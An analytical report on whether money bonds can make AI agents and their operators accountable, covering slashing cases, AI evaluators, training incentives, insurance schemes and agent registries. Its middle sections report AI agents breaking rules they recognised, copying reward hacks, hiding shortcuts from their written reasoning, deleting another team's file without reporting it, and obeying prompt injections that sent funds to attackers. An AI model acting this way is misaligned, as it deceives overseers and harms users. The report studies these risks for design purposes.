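Two votes to slash a bond concerned security failures rather than bad prices. On February 7, 2023, a hacker took $166,183 in fees from CoW's main contract by using permissions that a solver called Barter had forgotten to revoke. Barter had joined 11 days earlier. In *CIP-22*, Anna (2023) found gross negligence but no malicious intent. Barter repaid slightly more than the full amount within hours. Token holders voted from February 17 to 24, and 99.9% supported taking the money from the bond.

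The bond belonged to a pool that CoW DAO had funded to help new solvers join, so the vote moved CoW's money from one account to another. Barter's payment refilled the pool. If Barter had refused to pay, the DAO would have lost the money.

The GlueX case was similar. On November 7, 2024, automated traders exploited a faulty contract that GlueX had connected to CoW and took $76,783 of the protocol's money in 67 transactions. Most of the damage occurred in the first five minutes, and CoW contained it within about 40 minutes. GlueX publicly accepted blame and repaid everything the next day. In *CIP-55*, Chris and Angelidakis (2024) called the slashing "a procedural step" to move money from the pool to another CoW account. They proposed that cooperative solvers should in future repay the protocol directly, without slashing.

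In both cases, the blockchain showed how much money was missing and the solver didn't contest its responsibility. The votes therefore provide little evidence of how token holders would treat a solver that denied the facts. Both solvers also wanted to keep working with CoW, so they had a reason besides the bond to pay.

### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator could read the user's instructions, the booking and the agent's log within minutes, and would cost less than a jury. Wen and colleagues tested AI evaluators on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. They gave five models web access, asked each model every question three times, and compared its majority answer with UMA's final ruling.

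| Model | Agreed with UMA | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These percentages measure agreement with UMA's rulings, so if UMA ruled incorrectly, as it did on the mineral deal, a model that gave the right answer would count as wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but later news could still have influenced some answers. The models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

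A platform that asked Qwen Max each question three times and sent a case to human judges only when the answers varied would have missed most of the model's disagreements with UMA. Qwen Max disagreed with UMA on 28 questions but varied its answers on only 10 of the 259, so in at least 18 of the disagreements it gave the same answer all three times.

It is also hard to predict which tasks will need a human judge. Wen and colleagues asked four models to predict from each market's rules whether its outcome would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that most disputes arise from later events and conflicting reports rather than unclear rules.

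An AI agent also writes much of the evidence used to evaluate it. It might describe a failure as a success or include text that influences the evaluator. If the agent and the evaluator use the same model, they may also misread the same instruction in the same way. Signed records from the airline reduce these risks in task B, where the evaluator mainly has to compare a booking with five conditions. In task C, the evaluator could search the log for ignored quotes or obvious mistakes.

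*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) takes UMA's two levels as a model, with cheap automation for routine cases and human arbitration for the rest. For task B, an AI evaluator could decide first, and either party could appeal to a jury. Most cases would stay cheap, and the user and the operator would have a way to correct the evaluator's consistent mistakes.

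### Results that nobody measures

Better measurement doesn't always make a bond more useful. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If the employer pays more for measured results, workers spend less effort on the unmeasured tasks. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may neglect skills that the test doesn't cover. When the neglected work is important enough, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus.

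Something similar happened under CoW's fair-price rule. *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* describes a 2025 trade in which the rule's simple reference route would have given the user 25.97 cbBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. The user received 29.64, so the solver easily met the minimum. But a slightly more complex route would have given 29.67, and the solver directed a much larger gain to a trading pool in the same batch. That gain counted towards the solver's score, so the solver could benefit from it even though the user didn't receive it.

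CoW had a separate rule against such shifts, and its monitoring had flagged some of these trades, but the team was busy and didn't investigate in time. CoW later concluded that the solver owed the user at least 0.026 cbBTC, then worth about 0.86 ETH. In several other cases, solvers repaid the full amount they had shifted.

Task C is more vulnerable because the price is easy to measure and the supplier's reliability isn't. Suppose the agent has ten hours. Each hour of bargaining lowers the price by $300, and each hour of checking suppliers prevents an average of $500 in later losses. An agent that divides its time equally lowers the price by $1,500 and prevents an average of $2,500 in losses, which saves the user an average of $4,000 in total.

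Now suppose the operator forfeits a bond unless the agent lowers the price by $2,400. The agent spends eight hours bargaining and two checking suppliers. The price falls by another $900, but the user loses $1,500 worth of protection and ends up $600 worse off. The operator gets its bond back because the agent met the target. A larger bond would only increase the pressure to meet that target.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. In task C, the user could pay one agent a fixed fee to check suppliers, and have a second agent negotiate with the approved ones under a bond tied to the price. The second agent couldn't save time by skipping the checks, but the first would have little financial reason to do them well.

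## Whom does the penalty bind: the model, its operator or nobody?

Slashing the bond takes money from the operator, but the model makes the booking. A bond can improve the agent's work only if the threat of losing the money changes what the model does. The operator could tell the model about the bond, train it on results that include slashing, or make different decisions itself, such as using a better model, adding checks or declining risky tasks. The evidence is strongest for the bond's effect on the operator's own decisions.

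### Telling the model about the bond

An operator could tell the agent in its instructions that a failed booking will cost $250. The model has no money to lose, so any effect depends on how its training has shaped its response to such statements.

Some models mention penalties in their written reasoning. In an example OpenAI published, a model instructed not to use code wrote that "there is no penalty for using code" and questioned in its reasoning whether anyone would know. It then noted that its code would be visible and decided to comply. A stated penalty might therefore influence a model, but it might not when the model expects nobody to look.

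Models can also recognize a rule and break it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. The institute, AISI, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

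Disapproval doesn't seem to be enough to stop agents from cheating either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied even cheats labeled "rejected".

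None of these studies varied a monetary penalty, so they don't show how a model would respond to a $250 bond, or whether $2,500 would work better. A direct test would give one model the same bookings with different stated bonds. It would have to count false reports of success as well as failures, because the threat could make the model more careful or more likely to hide its mistakes.

Even if telling the model about the bond improved its behavior, that wouldn't be a reason to lock up money. The model usually can't check whether the bond exists, so an operator could get the same effect for free by falsely claiming to have posted a million dollars.

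### Training on slashed outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An operator that can train its model could subtract the value of any slashed bond from the score. The penalty would then affect the model directly, but the model could improve its score in two ways.

Suppose 10% of bookings fail, the detection rate is 0.90 and the bond is $250. Ignoring false slashes, the operator expects to forfeit $22.50 per booking. Halving the failures would save $11.25, and so would halving the detection rate by making failures look like successes. Both changes would improve a score based on slashing equally, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn.

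*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a similar setting, where an agent earns rewards for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still pays on average, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle. Suppose an agent can complete a booking only by using a prohibited website. Success earns $15, but a monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts $50 each time. Breaking the rule then earns $5 on average, while stopping earns nothing.

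Doubling the deduction to $100 would turn that gain into a $5 loss. But if further training taught the agent to evade the monitor in half the cases where it would have been caught, breaking the rule would pay $5 again. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe, and that better monitoring helps but doesn't remove the underlying problem. The argument is theoretical, so we can't infer from it how often this would happen with bonds.

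Google has seen part of this pattern in practice. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

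In a comparable run without the accidental exposure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The affected run was small and not part of a production model.

Slashing would resemble Google's accident if the judge relied on what the agent wrote. Under Recourse, for example, an arbitrator may have to work from the agent's activity log. Training on those rulings would penalize an agent for writing "I may have picked the wrong date" and reward one that made the same mistake without mentioning it. The resemblance would be much weaker if the judge relied on a record signed by the airline, although the agent could still exploit whatever the record leaves out.

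Good evidence about the outcome doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original version. The penalty didn't target cheating or admissions of cheating. The models still learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. An operator that trains its agent on slashing should therefore check a sample of results without relying on the agent's explanation.

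### What the operator can change

An operator that can replace a model doesn't have to influence it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two worst models.

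In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. An operator can't learn much from small differences, but the gap between 0.8% and 18.6% is probably real.

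Suppose each model cheated as often as it failed in task B. With a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-slash rate of 0.05, switching from Gemini 4 Hydrogen to GPT-6.2 Astra would save the operator about $2 per booking with a $13 bond and $38 with a $250 bond. The operator would switch if the better model's extra computing cost less than that per booking.

But cheating often means fooling whoever checks the work. If the judge caught only 10% of these failures, the saving with the $250 bond would drop to about $2. A bond can therefore steer operators towards honest models only if the judge can catch the dishonest ones. Actual failure rates in flight booking could also be quite different, because Gray Swan's scenarios measure cheating, and an honest agent can still pick the wrong date.

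The tracker shows that operators have a real choice of models, but it doesn't show whether a bond would affect that choice. Evidence that firms respond to penalties comes from other markets. For example, the CoW solver chose to take its capped penalty. Germany's wind auction is a less clear example.

An operator can also respond by declining difficult tasks. Suppose it makes $7 on a booking before any forfeits, posts a $250 bond, and faces a failure detection rate of 0.90. Even if the judge never slashes a successful delivery, the operator will lose money on average on any booking with more than about a 3% chance of failing. It may then refuse complicated trips or charge more for them. That response is useful when the agent can't do the job, but a user who would have accepted a 10% risk may find that nobody offers the service.

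### Operators with too little to lose

A penalty deters an operator only up to the amount the operator can pay. Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyses this limit. A person is judgment-proof if a court can order them to pay but they don't have the money. Someone with few assets has too little reason to prevent large losses, because most of the cost will fall on others.

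The non-refundable ticket for the wrong date cost the user $810. Suppose a $20 check reduces the probability of this mistake from 10% to 5%. The check prevents an average of $40.50 in harm, so it is worth running. An operator that must repay the full loss will run it, but one with only $100 in assets expects to save $5 and will skip it. It will also take on too many risky tasks, and it has little reason to buy insurance, since the premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its users.

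Shavell found that the problem is less severe if people are liable only when they have been careless. Suppose an operator with $250 owes nothing as long as it ran the check. Running the $20 check is then worthwhile because it saves the operator its entire expected payment of $25. If the operator must pay for every mistake, the check saves it only $12.50, which is less than the check costs. A failure bond lacks the advantage of carelessness-based liability because it depends on the outcome, but nobody has to find out whether the operator ran the check.

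A bond helps with the judgment-proof problem because the operator has to post the money before it can do any harm. In this example, the $20 check is worth its price only if the operator has more than $400 at stake. The operator with $100 can't post that much, so it either finds a backer or leaves the market. This protects users, but it also excludes operators who have little money and would have been careful.

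Some operators have plenty of money, but victims can't reach it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that blockchain accounts need not be tied to a real name and victims may have no way to identify whoever controls an agent. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money sometimes know who their customers are, but users can avoid the stricter ones. A bond can compensate the user without anyone having to find the operator, but only up to the amount of the bond. Marino and Juels describe an agent that tried to tip someone $100 in tokens and sent $450,000 worth by mistake. A bond sized for a $100 payment would have covered almost none of that loss.

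The hardest case is an agent that pays for its own computing from its own wallet and has no operator behind it. Slashing its bond binds nobody, though it can leave the agent without enough money to post its next bond, which would stop it from getting more work. This would remove a bad agent from the market but wouldn't give anyone a reason to build a better one.

### Keeping a reputation or cashing it in

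Reputation might discipline an operator whose money is out of reach, but only if the reputation is worth more to keep than to exploit. In Gatta and colleagues' model of this choice, an agent in each period either works honestly for a fee or takes some of the money it is handling and starts again with a damaged reputation. The agent makes the decision in the model, but with today's AI agents the operator would usually make it.

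In the model, a reputation consists of an average rating and the depth of the track record behind it. Improving either brings in more business, which increases both the future fees to lose and the money to steal, as described earlier.

The table applies the paper's formulas to an illustrative case, using values from the paper's numerical examples scaled to dollars. The operator earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money it handles. Starting again under a new identity costs $500, and the new identity attracts only $100 of business per period. The operator values each period's income 10% less than the previous period's. Reputations change so slowly that the amount of business stays constant unless the operator cheats.

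| Money handled per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 |
| $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,354 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |

The operator stays honest while it is small and cheats once it handles more than about $4,460 per period. Users who choose the operator with the best reputation would be choosing the one with the most to gain from cheating.

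A stake can prevent this. If locked capital costs 3% per period, a stake of about 8% of the money handled is enough to keep even the largest operator in the table honest. The earlier figure of 62% was much higher because it left out future business. But relying on future business is risky when the operator may not stay. If it values each period's income 20% less than the last, the required stake rises to about 41%.

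The cost of locking up capital can also make a stake less effective. Suppose an operator discounts the future by 5% per period and its locked capital costs 7.5% per period. An extra dollar of stake reduces the value of cheating by $1. But an honest operator pays 7.5 cents every period for as long as it stays, which has a present value of $1.50 if it stays indefinitely. The larger stake therefore makes cheating more tempting relative to staying honest.

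In the paper's model, this happens only to operators with enough business to prefer honesty anyway. Gatta and colleagues prove that raising the stake never turns an honest operator into a cheat when reputations change extremely slowly and the cost rate of locked capital stays below the fee rate. In their simulations of the full model, larger stakes also generally reduce the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable. When reputations change faster, the simple pattern in the table no longer holds, and a better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat at some levels and reduce it at others.

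Cheating is generally less common in the simulations when a cheat that is caught has to restart under a new identity than when it keeps its old one with a lower rating. A cheat that keeps its identity also keeps much of its track record, so it has less to rebuild.

Stakes have another drawback, even if every operator is honest. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never increases an honest operator's effort and may reduce it. In their model, effort improves the operator's reputation, which brings in more business. If the fee is 6%, the stake is half the money handled, and locked capital costs 3%, the operator keeps $4.50 from each extra $100 of business instead of $6, so it has less reason to work for a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

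The stake in this model punishes only theft, which is why the result differs from the earlier finding that a bond can make an operator take more care. An operator that does sloppy work gets its stake back and is hurt only by lower ratings. A failure bond also punishes sloppy work that leads to a failure, so more effort directly reduces the expected forfeit. If the task is short and failures are judged well, this effect could easily outweigh the capital cost. In task C, where the money stays locked for much longer and the judge may miss most bad work, the loss of effort is a more serious concern.

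### A trading partner or a loyal agent?

Order-flow auctions are built for solvers that act in their own interest. In task A, the solver may buy the 10 ETH with its own capital, hoping to resell them for more. The user needs only the promised $30,000, not the solver's advice or loyalty, and competition among solvers raises the amount promised. The solver does nothing wrong if it makes an extra $50 afterwards.

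A user expects more from an agent that has their budget, calendar and email. The law generally requires human agents to put their client's interests ahead of their own and not to make secret profits. An operator could violate both duties and still get its bond back. For example, it could buy seats in advance for $500 and have its agent sell them to users who had revealed they would pay up to $600, and the tickets would meet every condition.

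A bond can even create a conflict of interest between the operator and the user. Suppose an agent finds two tickets, one for $480 with a 5% chance that the booking fails and one for $560 with a 1% chance. A failure costs the user $250, which the bond would repay. The user should prefer the $480 ticket, since it saves $80 and the bond covers the extra risk. But that ticket would cost the operator an extra $10 in expected forfeits, and the operator gets none of the saving. A self-interested operator would have its agent book the $560 ticket.

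The agreement could fix this by giving the operator a share of any saving below the user's limit. In this example, a share of more than 12.5% would make the cheaper ticket worthwhile for both the user and the operator. Alternatively, the agent could present both tickets and let the user choose, with a smaller bond on the riskier one. Solvers don't need such provisions because they usually promise only a price. An AI agent is also expected to be loyal to the user, and its bond covers only the parts of that duty written into the agreement.

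### When users run their own agents

With a service like Dots, OpenAI supplies the model and runs the agent, so it is the obvious party to post a bond. But someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer is both the user and the operator. If they post a bond payable to themselves, slashing it only returns their own money. If the rules burn the money instead, a failed booking costs them even more.

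The developer of the model or the agent software could post the bond instead. It can correct mistakes that affect many users, and a bond would give it a reason to do so. But it can't see how each user has set up the agent or what they asked it to do, so its bond would probably cover only approved versions and settings, much as a manufacturer's warranty may exclude altered products. The developer would also face many claims at once if an update introduced a mistake.

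A bond posted by the user makes more sense when it protects someone else. In task C, a supplier might reserve materials after a user's agent places an order, and lose money if the agent then backs out. A bond payable to the supplier would give the user, who would be in the operator's position, a reason to supervise the agent.

### Instructions planted by outsiders

Some failures start with an attack, such as prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or email that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Marino and Juels describe one such attack, in which an agent called AIxbt sent the attacker about $100,000 worth of ether. The attacker should pay for such losses, but often nobody can identify the attacker, so the user bears the loss unless the operator covers it.

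The operator is usually in a better position to prevent the loss. It chooses the model, decides which actions need the user's approval, and can limit how much the agent may spend. The choice of model matters a great deal. Faisal reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, while Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. Those Gemini models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an operator that looked only at cheating rates might choose a model easier to attack.

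If the bond did not cover attacks, operators would also have an excuse not to pay. After any failed booking, the operator could say that a web page had misled its agent, and much of the evidence would be in the operator's own logs. The bond should therefore normally pay the user whatever the cause, and the operator can try to recover the money from the attacker.

Users could abuse this rule. Someone who no longer wanted a trip could send themselves an email telling the agent to wait until Saturday, then collect $250 for the missed deadline. The agreement could deny payment if the operator shows that the user planted the text or controlled its source. The operator could require the user's approval before the agent acts on instructions it finds in an email, which would also stop many genuine attacks.

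In an auction where the next-highest bidder serves as the backup, that bidder could profit by hiding instructions on a website that the winner's agent is likely to visit. If the agent followed them, its operator would lose both the job and the bond. A rule that makes operators pay for attacks therefore needs a separate penalty for competitors who cause them, and agents should save copies of the pages they read so that someone can trace the hidden text.

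Hidden text on a popular airline site could mislead many of an operator's agents in one afternoon and exhaust a shared pool of collateral, just as a faulty update could.

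## Which bonding schemes for AI agents exist, and are they used?

Developers and researchers have proposed several schemes that put money behind an agent's work, but there is little sign that operators use them outside tests. ERC-8183 and ERC-8210 are proposed standards for Ethereum, and AgentBond is a suggested extension to ERC-8183. The Agentic Risk Standard and Insured Agents add money from an underwriter or insurer. The table also includes verifiable agent insurance, described earlier, in which operators forfeit money when their agents break registered rules.

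| Scheme | Who posts money | What triggers the loss | Who decides | Who gets the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | User, who deposits the fee | Operator goes unpaid if the work is rejected or late | One evaluator | User gets the fee back | Still a draft in November 2026 |
| AgentBond | Operator | Failed job | Evaluator, or two of three reviewers in a dispute | User | On a test network in April 2026 |
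| ERC-8210 | Operator | Failed job, disputed evaluation or blocked payment | Claims resolver | Beneficiary named in advance | Proposal in spring 2026 |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Operator and underwriter | Failure covered by the policy | Evaluator or arbiter | User | Published code and a simulation |
| Insured Agents | Insurer, sometimes with a deductible from the operator | Proven misbehavior | Insurer, then a verifier | User | Design only |
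| Verifiable agent insurance | Operator | Broken rule | Verifier | User | 16 test claims |

### From escrow to bonds

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a job in which the user puts the fee in escrow, the operator submits the work, and a single evaluator accepts or rejects it. The operator receives the fee if the work is accepted; otherwise, the user gets it back. If the evaluator hasn't ruled by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund. The user may also be the evaluator, so a dishonest user could reject good work and keep both the work and the money.

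The operator posts no bond, so it can lose only its fee and the cost of the work. An example in the specification shows why this may not be enough. A user hires an agent to swap tokens, and an add-on contract passes the user's tokens to the operator when the job starts. The operator must deposit the new tokens before it can submit the job as done. But if it never submits anything, the user gets back only the fee. In task A, an operator could keep tokens worth $30,000 and give up a $15 fee.

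A developer called Trishir proposed AgentBond in the *ERC-8183* forum thread, objecting that the worst outcome for a bad agent is not getting paid. Under AgentBond, the operator posts a bond before accepting work, and the user receives it if the job fails. In a dispute, three reviewers compare the input, the agent's script and the output, and two of them have to agree. Trishir estimated blockchain fees of $10 to $30 per job on Ethereum's main network, which could exceed the whole fee for a flight booking, and 1 to 5 cents on cheaper networks such as Base.

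Test jobs in the same thread show how easily a software fault can look like a failed job. In one, the evaluator's program couldn't read the provider's address and rejected the work by default. Its developer said this wasn't a genuine evaluation, but the rejection was final. In another, the provider submitted its work to an older contract on a different network, so the contract for that job recorded nothing. No real money was at stake, but with a bond attached, either fault could have cost an honest operator more than its fee. Another team in the *ERC-8183* discussion was also using a test network to build an evaluator service, and it required no stake from evaluators while it prepared for an audit.

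*ERC-8210* proposes a way to compensate users for losses that a refund doesn't cover. In its opening example, a $10,000 data analysis never arrives. Escrow returns the $10,000, but the user may have lost much more if other work depended on the result. Under the proposal, the operator keeps a reserve of its own money and locks part of it for a particular job, specifying who may claim that part and until when. A claims resolver, separate from the job's evaluator, decides whether to pay.

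If the contract can't pay a claim in full, it pays nothing. For example, if a resolver approves a $250 claim but only $200 is available, the user receives nothing until someone adds $50. Such shortages should be rare because the contract locks money for each job separately. They are more likely with verifiable agent insurance, where one reserve covers all of an operator's sessions. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua and colleagues make claims wait in filing order until the reserve can cover them. If the operator has closed, users could wait forever.

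A participant in the ERC-8210 discussion pointed out that one person could control both the agent and the evaluator. The evaluator would approve worthless work, and the escrow would pay out without touching the operator's reserve. The proposer conceded that the draft's rules would block the user's claim, because the blockchain would show a completed job with no formal dispute. A later version could allow challenges after completion. Ethereum's editors had not merged the proposal into their official collection at that point.

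Verifiable agent insurance has a useful rule for a different problem: the operator holds the evidence and could withhold or alter it. After every recorded action, the user receives a signed fingerprint of the log so far. If the user files a claim, the operator has three days to hand over the full log. The user wins if the operator misses that deadline or the log doesn't match the fingerprint. The team ran 16 test claims across 13 sessions on Base's main network, while Bindschaedler and colleagues have run Recourse only in tests.

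Two other proposals, PACT and VCAP, are Internet drafts. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and publication doesn't imply approval or use.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust*, by a different Hua and colleagues, proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which treats the agent's fee and the user's funds separately. The fee always goes into escrow. If the agent needs the user's funds before anyone can check the result, the user can also buy protection from an underwriter.

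Suppose a user wants an agent to exchange US dollars for Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the operator sign the same agreement, which states the task, the deadline and what counts as success.
2. The user puts the fee in escrow.
3. The underwriter assesses the job and sets a premium for the user and collateral for the operator.
4. Once the user has paid and the operator has locked the collateral, the system releases the dollars to the agent.
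5. The operator submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the agreement.

If the exchange fails, the user gets the fee back and can claim the loss up to the policy's limit. The operator's forfeited collateral covers part of that payment. If the operator refuses to post collateral, the user can still go ahead but must sign a statement accepting the whole risk.

The simulation covered 5,000 jobs. The median job put about $55 at risk, and the average probability of failure was 15%. Each simulated user estimated an operator's failure rate from 100 past jobs, with some added error, and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. Operators were less willing to post larger amounts. When an operator refused, half of the users went ahead without cover.

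In one set of runs, the underwriter knew each job's true failure rate. With no markup on the premium, 44.6% of users bought cover, and average user losses fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, only 12.6% bought it, and losses fell by 24%. The underwriter's final balance was highest, at $9,431, with a 60% markup.

These loss figures leave out the premiums users paid. Suppose a job puts $100 at risk, has a 15% chance of failure, and requires $40 of collateral. The underwriter expects to pay 15% of the remaining $60, so the premium without a markup is $9. A user who pays it avoids an expected loss of $15 and is $6 better off on average. That $6 comes entirely from the operator's collateral. With a 60% markup, the premium is $14.40 and the user's average gain is only 60 cents. With a 100% markup, the premium is $18, so cover makes sense only for a user willing to pay extra for certainty.

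Without a markup, the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt, which the paper presents as evidence that a markup is necessary. But in the paper's model, a premium with no markup breaks even on average, so a small deficit in a single run may be bad luck. A real underwriter would still need a markup to pay its staff and build reserves.

In another set of runs, the underwriter could misjudge the risk. User losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter missed most of the risk and charged too little for cover. When it missed all of the risk, it ended up $67,483 in debt. The simulation kept paying claims after the money ran out, but real users would have gone unpaid.

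The paper also reports that failures became less common, by 12% to 23% in the runs that varied the markup. Failures fell because some operators refused to post collateral and their jobs were cancelled. Riskier jobs required more collateral, so they were more likely to be cancelled. The simulation fixed each job's probability of failure in advance, so the result doesn't show that collateral made operators more careful.

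### Insured Agents

In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) propose that an insurer post the stake on the operator's behalf. The operator pays a premium and may also post a smaller deductible, which the insurer takes if the agent misbehaves. Users can check that an agent has enough cover before hiring it.

The insurer can see more than the user because the operator gives it private access to the agent. The insurer might read the agent's logs, or check which program is running inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer's processor. In task B, the user would see only the ticket and the agent's report, while the insurer could see that the agent had misread the date and skipped a check. Operators would accept this access because they need insurance to win valuable work, and showing private logs to one insurer is less intrusive than publishing them.

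Different insurers could examine different risks. One might test whether outsiders can manipulate the model, while another checks that the agent's wallet limits its spending. A main insurer would then rely on both assessments to decide whether to post the final bond.

A user who suffers a loss files a claim with a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the user can post an additional bond, which the insurer has to match, and a verifier decides. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. The insurer has the best evidence, but it also has to pay if that evidence supports the user. Hu and Chen's model avoids this conflict of interest by assuming that the verifier always discovers the truth, but a real verifier might have to rely on logs that the insurer chose to disclose.

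They prove that, under their assumptions, agents behave honestly and insurers pay valid claims if three conditions hold:

- The insurer's stake is at least as large as the user's loss.
- The agent's deductible plus the value of its future business is greater than what it would gain by misbehaving.
- The user gains enough from winning a dispute to justify the verifier's fee.

The insurer's stake doesn't appear in the second condition, so it compensates the user without deterring the agent. Suppose an operator could save $40 by abandoning a booking and has a $10 deductible. It will behave honestly only if the future business it would lose is worth more than $30. An operator that can easily start again under a new name may lose much less.

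The paper writes the third condition as 2L + B > F, where L is the user's loss, B is the bond and F is the verifier's fee. This counts the loss twice. A user who wins gains L + B − F compared with dropping the claim, so the condition should be L + B > F. With a $40 loss, a $10 bond and a $60 fee, the published condition is met, but disputing would leave the user $10 worse off. If the loser pays the whole fee, as the proposal's rules require, a user with a valid claim gains by disputing, no matter how large the fee is.

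### What an outside backer changes

Outside money helps operators with little capital. If an operator needs $25,000 to back its open bookings but has only $5,000, an insurer could post the other $20,000, so a careful newcomer could compete with larger firms.

The operator then has to pay the insurer for taking on the risk. If 2% of bookings fail and each failure costs $250, the insurer pays out an average of $5 per booking. With a 30% markup, the premium would be $6.50, a large part of a $15 fee.

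Insurance can also make the operator less careful. In the earlier example, a $2 check cuts the failure rate from 20% to 2%, which would reduce expected claims from $50 to $5 per booking. A fully insured operator that pays a fixed premium saves $2 by skipping the check, but this raises the insurer's expected claims by $45. An insurer that can see from the logs whether the check ran could charge a lower premium to operators that run it. A deductible of about $11 would also make the check worthwhile for the operator if the judge never made mistakes.

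Both schemes also depend on finding someone willing to take the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group, in which more than 90% of business leaders said they needed cover designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more for it. But Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* reports that AIG, W.R. Berkley and other large insurers are taking steps to drop AI liabilities from their ordinary business policies, and that specialist cover isn't widely available. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says insurers mostly haven't priced the risk where existing policies still cover agents.

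### What the agent registries show

ERC-8004, a system that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, gives agents a public identity and a place to collect reviews. It also has a planned registry for independent checks of agents' work, including checks backed by stakes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base until May 13, 2026, and found no live version of this registry on any of the three.

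The researchers counted 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only roughly 12,000 had a valid registration file that listed at least one service (3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin and Chen (2026) analyzed a larger set of 386,665 identities and 11.64 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. Neither the number of identities nor the number of payments shows how many agents do useful work.

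The payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace were small. Among agents on Base that had received at least one such payment, the median total was 70 cents and the mean was $16.74. The true totals are higher because these figures exclude escrowed payments and payments to wallets that several agents share. Still, 70 cents wouldn't pay for one juror at the $4 rate used earlier, so for most of these agents, a bond that needed human judgment would cost more than the work was worth.

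Reviews can't replace bonds here. Depending on the network, 98.7% to 100% of reviews included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses. The median cost of raising an agent's average score above 90 was about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. If a platform required smaller bonds from agents with good scores, almost anyone could cheaply qualify for the discount.

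Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. After they removed the flagged reviews, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had no reviews left. A shared source of funds doesn't prove that reviewers are working together, since customers of the same exchange might share one. But some patterns are hard to explain innocently. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts that each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts made no further transactions.

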